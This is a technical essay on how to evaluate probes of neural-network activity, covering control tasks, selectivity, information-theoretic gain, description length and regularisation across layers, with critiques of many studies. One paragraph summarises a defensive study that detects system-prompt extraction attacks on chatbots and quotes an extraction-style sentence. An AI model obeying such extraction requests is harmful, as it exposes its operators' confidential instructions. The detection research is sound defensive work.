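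A shuffled-label control is still worth running to check the procedure. If its held-out accuracy is clearly above chance, something has gone wrong. For example, the code may be scoring the probe on its own training examples, or the researcher may have used the test labels to choose which hidden units to include. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) accurately describes this check as a test of whether held-out performance depends on the link between labels and hidden activity, not just on the balance of labels or the fitting procedure.

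### How recent papers use the two controls

In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". They don't mention that each label must stay attached to something that recurs, so a researcher who followed their definition literally could easily shuffle the labels instead.

This seems to have happened in *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026), a study of models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the answer letter, from A to D. For their control task, they cite Hewitt and Liang. They gave each of 191 questions a fixed random letter and ran five-fold cross-validation. Each hidden vector has 2,048 numbers and each training set has about 153 questions, so by Cover's formula a linear probe could fit any labelling of the training set if its points are in general position.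 The probe's expected control accuracy was still 25 per cent, because each question appears only once and so no test question has a label that the probe could have memorised.

The "selectivity" in that study is therefore roughly accuracy minus 25 points, and 25 is too low a baseline. The correct answer was A for 71 of the 191 questions, so always answering A scores 37.2 per cent. For probes applied just before the model answers, the researchers report selectivity above 25 points in all five versions of their model. The weakest of those probes was right 48.7 per cent of the time, only 11.5 points better than always answering A. Drawing the control labels with the same frequencies as the real labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, would have avoided most of this problem.

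*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a shuffled-label control for a three-way task in 13 language models. Accuracy averaged 33.2 per cent with shuffled labels, against 69 to 91 per cent with the real labels. Shuffled-label accuracy was 32.8 per cent for both the smallest model, with 90 million parameters, and the largest, with 32 billion. These results are reassuring about the procedure, but they also show how insensitive this control is to network size.

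Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of result. To detect requests meant to extract a chatbot's confidential instructions, they append a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to each request and record the probability the chatbot assigns to each word of that sentence. A small neural network uses these probabilities to classify the request as an attack or harmless. They score the classifier by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless request, so 0.5 is chance. After they shuffled the labels among samples, every AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.531, and they take this as confirmation that their classifiers had not memorised specific samples.

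Those scores would be near 0.5 for any classifier, however much it had memorised. Templates do recur in this dataset. The attacks come from 83 of them, and two of the four test sets reuse templates from the training data. A control task could have given each template a fixed random label, to measure how well the classifier can do by recognising templates. *The Model's Tell* has better evidence against memorising elsewhere. On attacks from templates that were not in the training data, the main version of the method still had an AUROC of at least 0.94 for every chatbot. The conclusion is probably right, but the shuffled labels don't support it.

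Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* and explained the difference. They probed two language models at 19 points during training. For tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, the same word types occur in the training and test data, so a control probe can score well by memorising them. In another group of tasks, the probe predicts statistics such as how common a word or a short sequence of words is. For these, the researchers put different words and sequences in the test set, so memorising can't help, and the control probe's R² was negative throughout. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's, so on these tasks it is higher than the real probe's score.

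Selectivity was negative for two of Wang and colleagues' grammatical tasks, predicting how far a word is from its head and how deep it is in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both depend more on the rest of the sentence than on the word itself, and the probes could decode the word's identity more easily than either. Selectivity on both tasks rose steadily during training, and the negative values don't mean that the network had learned nothing about them. The control scores barely changed during training, so for many tasks the selectivity curve was the accuracy curve shifted up or down.

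### Random labels for positions

Outside language, the researcher has to choose what to use in place of the word type. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used positions in a sequence. They had language models solve problems step by step, saved the hidden vector at each token, and inserted each vector into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. A vector counts as "recovering" if the second run gives the correct answer. Linear probes predicted which vectors were recovering with a mean AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

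Vectors from early in the solution are recovering more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating a vector's position in the solution. The researchers kept all vectors from one question in the same fold, which prevents a question from appearing in both training and test data. Token positions still appear in both, because every question has a first token, a second token and so on.

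Their first control assigns each position a random label that stays the same across all questions. This is Hewitt and Liang's construction with positions in place of words. The control probes had a mean AUROC of 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen, so mean selectivity was 0.221 and 0.197. On some tasks, the control probes learned the random labels much better. For multistep arithmetic in LLaMA, the real probe scored 0.879 with a selectivity of 0.132, so the control probe must have scored about 0.747.

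The second control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, separately within each fold. If 30 per cent of the vectors at position 12 are labelled as recovering, 30 per cent still are after the shuffle, but those labels are assigned to questions at random. The probe can therefore learn only the recovery rate at each position. Control AUROC was 0.552 and 0.532, and mean selectivity was 0.284 and 0.263. This control measures how well a probe could do from position alone, rather than whether it can memorise arbitrary labels, so it addresses the original worry more directly. The real probe beat the control in all 50 combinations of task and model, though for causal judgement in Qwen the margin was only 0.042 and the real probe's AUROC was 0.524.

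### Shuffled ratings and R²

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten language models for 58 properties of words, most of them based on people's ratings or reactions, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is. They fitted ridge regressions on random sets of 4,000 words, then repeated the fits with the values shuffled among the words. This is a label shuffle, because each word has one value for each property and appears in only one fold, so no word is in both the training and test data. They define selectivity as R² on the real values minus R² on the shuffled values.

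With accuracy, a shuffled control stays at chance. With R² it can fall well below zero, and in this study it ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. A probe trained on shuffled ratings learns noise, so its predictions for new words scatter around the average for no good reason. If the scatter has variance v and is unrelated to the true ratings, then

R² = −v / Var(ratings)

The shuffled R² therefore falls as the probe fits more noise, so subtracting it from the real R² raises selectivity when it should lower it. For example, two probes might both have a real R² of 0.40, but shuffled R² values of −0.05 and −0.50. The second probe fits far more noise, yet its selectivity is 0.90, compared with 0.45 for the first.

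Ranking layers by selectivity instead of raw R² can change which layer appears best. In BERT-type models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network in about 30 per cent of cases by raw R² but only 7 per cent by selectivity. Only differences between the layers' control scores can have caused that change. Researchers who shuffle labels and score by R² should report the real and control scores separately, or compare the real R² with zero.

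### A control for the lever game

In the lever game, the better lever stays the same for a whole episode, so a matching control gives each episode one random label. The researcher shuffles the 40 real labels (23 "right" and 17 "left") among the episodes and gives all 50 vectors from each episode that episode's new label. They then train the same kind of probe on the same folds. A single shuffle can resemble the real labelling by chance, so they should repeat the shuffling and training many times and average the results.

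Each episode now gets a random label. Each fold contains whole episodes, so no test episode occurs in training. Hewitt and Liang's ceiling on control accuracy is therefore chance, and the control is a label shuffle between episodes. If steps from the same episode appeared in both the training and test data, the ceiling would be 100 per cent and the control could reveal memorising.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a closely related control for probes of networks that track a running quantity, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. The researchers shuffled whole sequences of labels among the input sequences, which preserves how the labels change from step to step. On the odd-or-even task, mean control accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes were at least 99.97 per cent accurate. The researchers call the difference selectivity, but any probe would score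 at the baseline on this control if the test sequences were new to it.

To measure memorising while keeping episodes whole, the lever researcher needs to attach random labels to something that recurs across episodes, such as recent history. If they class each payoff as high or low, a step has four possible combinations of lever and payoff, and the last three steps have 4³ = 64. They can give each of these 64 histories a random label and train a probe to predict it. If that probe scored 65 per cent, the real probe, which scored 80 per cent, would have a selectivity of 15 points. A high control score would mean that the real probe could have memorised which lever tends to go with each recent history, without the network having worked out which lever is better. Labelling the 50 step numbers instead would be a poor choice, even though they also recur. The better lever doesn't depend on the step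 number, so memorising a label for each one couldn't help a probe with the real task.

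## Is selectivity the right measure?

Selectivity penalises a probe for being able to memorise, so it favours simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should instead use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. They treat a probe as a tool for estimating how much information the hidden activity carries about a variable. On that view, a better-performing probe gives a better estimate, no matter how it makes its predictions.

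### The argument for the best-performing probe

The quantity to estimate is the mutual information that Harding also uses, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h). Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities p of each value of Z given h. A probe provides approximate probabilities q, and its expected cross-entropy on new data is

H_q(Z | h) = H(Z | h) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that the probe loses because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, so

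I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z | h)

and the gap between the two sides is KL(p ‖ q). In the lever game, the linear probe with an expected loss of 0.7 bits showed that the hidden activity carries at least 0.3 bits about the better lever. If a neural-network probe has an expected loss of 0.5 bits, it shows that the activity carries at least 0.5. Both statements are true, but the second is closer to the real figure. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the network encodes the variable or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because the two are the same thing when the goal is to estimate mutual information.

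### Hidden activity holds as much information as the sentence

The same framework leads to a stranger result. By the data-processing inequality, no function c can add information about Z to what it receives:

I(Z; h) ≥ I(Z; c(h))

BERT computes its vectors from a sentence S, so the vectors cannot carry more information about grammar than S does. If every sentence also produces different vectors, some function could in principle turn the vectors back into the sentence. That function can't add information either, so S cannot carry more than the vectors do. The two amounts must therefore be equal:

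I(Z; S) = I(Z; BERT(S))

A researcher who accepts this knows the answer before training any probe. The activity contains exactly as much information about grammar as the text.

The proof assumes that no two words in context get the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues consider this mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, though they ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. For any two different prompts, the weight settings that give both the same final vector form a set of zero volume. Random initialization and gradient descent both have zero probability of producing weights in that set. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each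 of several models and found no pair with the same vector. Their proof doesn't cover BERT, which isn't a decoder-only model, but the assumption looks safe.

The proof holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so a language model carries as much information about grammar before training as after it, as measured by mutual information. But when Zhang and Bowman gave their probes little training data, probes on the trained network beat probes on the untrained one by 20 points. Training changed something that mutual information doesn't measure. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, the reason is not that the information is missing. That seems right for anything the text determines, but it also means we learn little about the network by showing that the information is present.

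### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines, but they object to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. In a control task every word has one label, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best solution is also a trivial lookup table, which gives each word its label from the training data and every new word the most common label. The table's accuracy is 1 − o × e, where o is the share of test words that are new and e is the share of labels that differ from the most common one. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why researchers should penalise memorising at all, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

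The lookup table is a weak objection. Its accuracy is essentially the ceiling that Hewitt and Liang had already given for the control task, which is meant to measure how closely a probe can imitate such a table. The defence of memorising also overlooks part of the problem. A network that had memorised each word's usual part of speech would represent something about parts of speech, but the worry is that the probe has memorised it from the labels the researcher supplied.

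The objection is stronger when researchers use selectivity to choose a probe. For finding heads, Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe was more selective than their neural network probe with two hidden layers, but 4.9 points less accurate. A researcher who chose the bilinear probe would miss information that the network probe could decode. Hewitt and Liang accept this and say that a researcher might sometimes prefer the more powerful probe.

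### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues propose a baseline that keeps the real labels and changes the probe's input. A control function c discards part of what the hidden vector carries. Theirs identifies which word the vector belongs to, which is possible in principle if all vectors are unique, and replaces it with a fixed vector for that word. Nothing about the rest of the sentence survives. The gain is the information lost in this step:

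G = I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h)) = H(Z | c(h)) − H(Z | h)

In practice, the researcher trains one probe on the hidden activity and another on the fixed word vectors, then subtracts the first probe's loss from the second's. The difference estimates how much information about the variable the activity adds to the word alone. With perfect probes, it would equal the information the whole sentence adds, because the activity contains everything in the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept the odd consequence that we would learn about language from perfect probes, but nothing about the network.

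They measured the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. Their fixed word vectors came from fastText, a method that learns vectors for words from large amounts of text. For each estimate they trained 50 neural-network probes and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. One task was to predict parts of speech, and the other was to predict dependency labels, the grammatical relation between a word and its head, such as "subject". Some of the results were as follows, in bits:

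| Language and task | H(Z) | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Korean, part of speech | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Turkish, part of speech | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| English, dependency label | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Turkish, dependency label | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

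BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9 per cent. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, but by 12 per cent at most. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

That conclusion depends on measuring the gain as a percentage of H(Z), the total uncertainty, most of which fastText had already removed. For English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of what remained.

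### Why some gains are negative

A real gain cannot be negative, because the fixed word vector is a function of the hidden vector. The estimate can be, because neither probe is perfect:

estimated G = G + KL₂ − KL₁

A probe on BERT's activity loses KL₁ bits, and a probe on fastText vectors loses KL₂ bits. The Turkish result of −0.13 means that the BERT probe lost at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, since a probe may need many examples to learn how BERT's vectors identify words. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Marathi had the fewest training words, 2,997, and a gain of 0.14 bits on parts of speech, while Finnish had 162,584 words and a gain of −0.06 bits.

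This also weakens the case for always using the best probe. A better probe always tightens the bound on mutual information, but the gain is the difference between two such estimates, and improving only one probe can make that difference less accurate.

Another comparison in the same experiment suggests that the estimates reflect more than the amount of information. The researchers also tried "one-hot" inputs, which identify each word but contain nothing else about it. If every word has its own fastText vector, the two kinds of input carry the same information. Yet for English parts of speech, the one-hot probe left 0.64 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39. This 0.25-bit difference is larger than BERT's gain over fastText, and it comes from how easily a probe can learn from each kind of vector.

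### Ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this other way of understanding probes. BERT may make information about grammar easier to extract without adding any. A simple probe can show whether the information is in a form that later parts of a system could easily use. They don't offer a way to measure ease, and they warn that counting a probe's layers doesn't measure it, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is large enough. They end by urging researchers to study ease of extraction instead of probe size or quantity of information. This is a large concession, because many people who use simple probes were already interested in ease of extraction.

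In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), two of the original researchers, call the earlier conclusion "rather unintuitive". They define information from the point of view of an agent with limited knowledge and data, for whom processing can add information.

Another approach, predictive V-information, counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors V can use. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, explain the idea using a math problem with only one answer. The problem determines the answer, so the answer has no uncertainty in Shannon's sense, but someone still has to work it out. If V is the family of linear classifiers, the lever agent's hidden activity can have more V-information about the better lever than its raw history of pulls and payoffs does, even though it cannot have more mutual information.

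### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden vectors. If the sender and receiver have the same trained probe, a label to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is 1 bit if p is 50 per cent and about 0.15 bits if p is 90 per cent. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total also includes the bits needed to convey it. If a probe had memorised thousands of labels, the labels would take few bits to send, but the probe itself would take many.

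The online code includes this cost without ever sending the probe's weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, its random seed and the training procedure. They divide the data into blocks. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block held 0.1 per cent of the examples, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubled the total sent so far.
2. Alice sends the labels in the first block without using a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
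3. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the first block. The two probes are identical, so Alice can use hers to encode the labels in the second block and Bob can use his to decode them.
4. They train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, use it for the next block, and repeat until Bob has every label.

The total length in bits is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | vectors in block i + 1)

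where t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum runs over all the later blocks. If probes need many examples before they predict well, the early blocks are expensive and the code is long. A short code means that a probe can learn the task quickly.

For the lever game, the blocks might end after 5, 10, 20 and 40 episodes. Sending the first 250 labels takes 250 bits. If the later probes average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 bits per label, the remaining blocks take 225, 400 and 700 bits. The total is 1,575 bits, compared with 2,000 without a probe. This reduction of 425 bits exaggerates the evidence, however, because the code treats the 2,000 labels as separate. All 50 labels in an episode are the same, so Alice could have sent one per episode, for a total of 40 bits.

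Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, does send the weights, but only as precisely as the task requires. Its length is the number of bits needed to send the weights plus the expected number needed to send the labels. Training also removes units the probe doesn't need.

They tested both codes on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In each cell, the real task comes first and the control task second.

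| Hidden activity | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real and control tasks differs by only 5.6 points, but the variational code for the control task is more than five times as long as the code for the real task. The control probe also had to be much larger to reach high accuracy. After training, it kept 272 and 260 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the real task kept 55 and 35.

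On the word embeddings, accuracy is higher for the control task than for the real one. A control label depends only on the word, which the embedding identifies, whereas a word's part of speech also depends on context, which the embedding lacks. The control labels are therefore easier to predict once a probe has learned them, but learning them takes more bits. Voita and Titov treat the higher control accuracy as an error that description length corrects, but it correctly measures how well the trained probe predicts the labels, which is a different question from how hard they are to learn.

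Description length is more stable than accuracy. Changing only the random seed reversed which of ELMo's two layers gave the more accurate probe, while the two layers' code lengths stayed well apart. Description length also separates trained networks from random ones, even with the full training set. In a second part-of-speech experiment, Voita and Titov randomised every weight above ELMo's embeddings. Accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

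But the two codes disagreed at layer 2 on another task, coreference, which is deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was shorter (55 against 65).

Description length also doesn't settle which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better. It favours layer 1, where the code for the real task is shorter, whereas selectivity favoured layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes on layer 1 get more help from word identity. The code for the control task is also shorter at layer 1, which fits that suspicion. A short code shows that the labels are easy to learn from the activity, but the probe may still be learning them through a shortcut such as word identity.

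### How different are selectivity and gain?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's original distinction. They rearrange the formula for a probe's loss:

H_q(Z | h) = H(Z) − I(Z; h) + KL(p ‖ q)

A probe's loss can be low because the mutual information between the representation and the label is high, or because the KL term is small. "An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes" interprets a small KL term as the probe having learned the task. But a small KL term means only that the probe's probabilities are close to the true ones, which Pimentel and colleagues would call a good estimate.

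Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and gain are equivalent. If selectivity uses cross-entropy instead of accuracy, the error in each measure is the difference between two KL terms, plus a constant. Each error is small if the probe fits the real task and its control about equally well. To show that the two errors match, Zhu and Rudzicz assume that control labels are independent of the hidden activity and that a control function's output is independent of the real labels. Neither assumption fits the original proposals, in which the control label depends on the word and the control function preserves the word. The argument works better for shuffled labels and random vectors.

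Their experiment doesn't show close agreement either. They trained probes for parts of speech on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked the probes by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlation between the two was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, which suggests that the rankings are nearly unrelated. They say that the criteria "highly agree" because these figures are similar to the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, but those were also low, at 0.06 to 0.18. The choice of criterion could therefore greatly affect which probe a researcher selects.

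### A prompting method that memorises well

Control tasks rest on the idea that only the probe can learn random labels. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found an exception. They gave the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by a word from it, and had it predict a symbol for the word's part of speech. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors, placed before the text to steer the model towards the task. They compared this method with two ordinary probes.

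| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Neural-network probe | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

With random weights in GPT-2, prompting did barely better than always choosing the most common part of speech, which scores 12.58 per cent. This suggests that the prefix learns very little on its own. But with trained weights, prompting had the highest control accuracy, so it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, 19.80 points against 40.81 for the linear probe. Li and colleagues point out that prompting's control accuracy fell sharply when they randomised GPT-2, so control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. The ordinary probes' control accuracy also fell, but by much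 less.

This is a good objection to treating control accuracy as a property of the probe alone, but it doesn't remove the concern raised by the 74.48 per cent. The prefix changes GPT-2's internal activity, and together the prefix and the trained model could learn arbitrary labels for many words. They may have learned some real parts of speech in the same way. The random-network test shows that the method works only with a trained model, but it cannot show that the model represented parts of speech before the researchers trained the prefix.

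### Can a data split replace a control task?

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, investigated why language models are bad at counting letters. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they tested did little better than guessing when asked how often a letter occurs in a word. Yet linear probes on the activity at the end of the word gave the right count more than 80 per cent of the time at most layers. The researchers conclude that the models encode the answer but later layers suppress it. They ran no control task because no test word appeared in the training set, which they say makes memorising impossible.

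The usual control task would be useless here, since a probe can't beat chance on it when no test word appears in training. But the probe could still have learned something useful from its training labels. Language models divide many words into smaller pieces, called tokens, and although this experiment used different words for training and testing, those words could share tokens. For example, the token "tion" can end both a training word and a test word. A probe could learn that words ending in "tion" contain an "i" and apply this to new words. A control task that gives each final token a random label could measure this effect.

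Related words cause a similar problem. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to spell out tokens from their embeddings and tested it only on tokens it hadn't seen. For RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, it spelled 31.8 per cent of them correctly. This fell to 17.7 per cent when they removed from the training data any tokens that were similar to the test tokens or were other forms of the same word. For whole words in the smaller RoBERTa-Base, it fell from 43.0 to 9.9 per cent. So when the probe was tested only on unseen tokens, it could still draw heavily on what it had learned from related words. But it spelled nothing correctly from random vectors, so the trained embeddings did contain some information about spelling.

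Datta and colleagues also argue that a probe cannot work out letter counts from a token's identity without access to its spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, show how it partly could. About 12 per cent of English words contain a "y", but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so a probe that can identify adverbs can make good guesses about which words contain a "y" without any record of their spelling. Their probe, given only grammatical features such as part of speech, predicted letters much better than their random controls.

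The last argument is that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise, but Hewitt and Liang's results had already shown that linearity is not enough to prevent memorisation. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) gives Datta and colleagues some support. It reports that a linear classifier could not extract characters from token embeddings. The task was to name the character at a given position, not to count a letter, but the result suggests that linear probes don't get spelling from embeddings easily.

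Kaushal and Mahowald's main experiment also gave an encouraging result. It kept forms of the same word on one side of the train-test split and tested whether a neural-network probe could detect individual letters. The probe scored 93.7 out of 100 on embeddings from the language model GPT-J and 48.4 on random vectors, with chance at about 50. The models that Datta and colleagues studied probably also contain some kind of letter information. To find out how much of their probes' accuracy depends on it, they would need to keep related words on the same side of the split and run the same probes on random vectors.

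### What each measure answers

For the lever agent, the bound on mutual information gives a lower limit on how much information the hidden activity carries about the better lever. For this purpose, the researcher should use the best probe they can train, since a weak one only makes the bound looser.

Gain measures how much the activity adds to a simpler source of information. Instead of a word, the researcher could use the latest pull and payoff as that source. If a probe given only the pull and payoff has a loss of 0.95 bits and the probe on hidden activity has a loss of 0.7 bits, the estimated gain is 0.25 bits. This would suggest that the activity carries useful information from earlier steps, though a random network might carry some of it too. Conditional probing, a related method, measures what the activity adds when the probe also has the simpler source.

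Selectivity measures how much better a probe does on the real labels than on random labels assigned to recurring items. It is useful when a researcher suspects that the probe has memorised which lever goes with which recent history.

Description length measures how much data, or how complex a probe, it takes to decode the better lever well. To find out whether training made the better lever easier to decode, the researcher should compare the description length for the trained agent with those for untrained copies.

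## How much should the probe be regularised?

A probe needs a heavy enough penalty on large weights to keep it from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. But if the penalty is too heavy, the probe can miss a variable that the hidden activity carries clearly but only along directions in which the activity varies little. This effect is easiest to calculate for ridge regression.

### How the penalty shrinks each direction

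Let H be a table of n hidden vectors, one per row, with each unit's mean subtracted, and let y be the list of labels, also with its mean subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise the squared error plus the penalty:

‖y − Hw‖² + λ‖w‖²

To see what λ does, describe the activity by its principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another and ordered by how much the activity varies along them. The singular value decomposition H = USVᵀ gives these directions as the columns of V. Each has a singular value s, and s² is n times the variance along that direction. At the minimum, (HᵀH + λI)w = Hᵀy, which splits into a separate equation for each direction:

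(s² + λ) × weight = s × (u · y)

Here u is the matching column of U, which lists the examples' positions along the direction, scaled to length 1. The direction's contribution to the predictions is therefore

[s² / (s² + λ)] × (u · y) u

Without a penalty, the factor in square brackets is 1. With one, it shrinks every direction's contribution, and it shrinks low-variance directions most. Suppose a researcher has 100 hidden vectors whose variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another:

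| Direction | s² | Factor at λ = 100 | Factor at λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Variance 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The penalty can lower a classifier's accuracy because it shrinks some contributions more than others. Halving every contribution would not change accuracy, because each prediction would stay on the same side of the boundary. Suppose the low-variance direction has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and the high-variance direction is irrelevant but happens to have a correlation of 0.1 with it in the training data. If the activity is normally distributed within each class, a probe with no penalty gets about 90 per cent of new examples right. With the same network activity, it gets 89 per cent at λ = 100 but 55 per cent at λ = 10,000, because the accidental correlation then has about six times as much influence on its predictions as the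 real one.

A light penalty, by contrast, lets the probe fit random labels. The probe's effective number of adjustable weights is the sum of the factors for all directions. Suppose the lever agent's 1,600 training vectors have a variance of 10 along 16 directions and 0.01 along the other 240. With no penalty, the probe has 256 effective weights and can account for about 16 per cent of the variance in coin-toss labels. At λ = 16 it has about 136 effective weights. At λ = 1,600 it has about 17 and can account for only about 1 per cent of that variance. But if the agent encodes the better lever in one of the 240 low-variance directions, a probe with λ = 1,600 will probably miss it.

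Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but it behaves similarly. A direction with little variance needs a large weight to affect the predictions, and the penalty discourages large weights.

### Why one setting doesn't suit every layer

Logistic regression in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, has a setting called C, which the *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression* documentation defines as the inverse of regularisation strength. The default is 1.0, and many researchers keep it. The same C can penalise one probe heavily and another lightly, depending on the number of training examples and the scale of the network's activity.

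The number of examples matters because C is set against the total loss, which grows with the data. Mehrafarin and Konstas write their probe's objective as the average cross-entropy plus (α/2)‖w‖², and give the conversion

C = 1 / (α × number of training examples)

A researcher who trains on more data at the same C also weakens the penalty. At C = 1, α falls from 0.01 with 100 examples to 0.000625 with 1,600. The same happens in the ridge formula at a fixed λ, because s² grows with n. At λ = 100, a direction with variance 1 keeps half its contribution with 100 examples and 94 per cent with 1,600.

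The scale of the activity matters even more. Multiplying the activity by *a* lets the probe make the same predictions with weights 1/*a* as large, which makes the L2 penalty 1/*a*² as large. This has the same effect as dividing the regularisation strength λ by *a*².

In transformers, the activity tends to grow from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which most probes of language models use. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that even an addition perpendicular to the existing vector makes it longer, so the vector will grow unless later layers systematically cancel earlier ones. The growth measurements below come from *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) for the first three models, over five probed layers, and from *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) for the others,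 over the range of layers it analysed. The last column squares the growth to estimate how much weaker the penalty from a fixed λ becomes.

| Model | Growth in average vector length | Fixed λ becomes lighter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 3.1 | 10 |
| Llama | 8.8 | 77 |
| Pythia | 3.7 | 14 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 | 19 |

The estimate assumes that activity grows equally in every direction, which is only roughly true. Part of a vector's length may be the same for every input, and the probe's offset absorbs that part. A few units can also account for much of the length. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) cites earlier work that found individual values more than 3,000 times the mean. Even so, a 77-fold change in the penalty could easily make a variable in a direction with little activity seem to appear halfway through the network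 when it was there from the start. Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found that vectors at each layer were 4.8 to 20.1 times longer in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama, so a fixed λ would penalise Llama's probe roughly 20 to 400 times more heavily.

Probing studies often use the same penalty for every layer. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used a ridge penalty of 200 on every probed layer of four language models, from 31 layers in the smallest model to 59 in the largest. It combined the layers' scores into one prediction, so its results did not depend on any single layer having a suitable penalty. A study that ranked layers by these scores would need the penalty to suit each layer.

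Standardising the activity removes much of the problem. Once every unit has a variance of 1, layers of the same width have the same total variance, and no unit gets a lighter penalty just because its values are large. The means and standard deviations should come from the training data only. But standardisation does not equalise the variances of the principal directions. If many units rise and fall together, the direction they share still has a large variance and others have little, so the penalty will still suppress more low-variance directions in a layer with highly correlated units. Standardisation also scales up units that barely vary, whether they carry information or noise.

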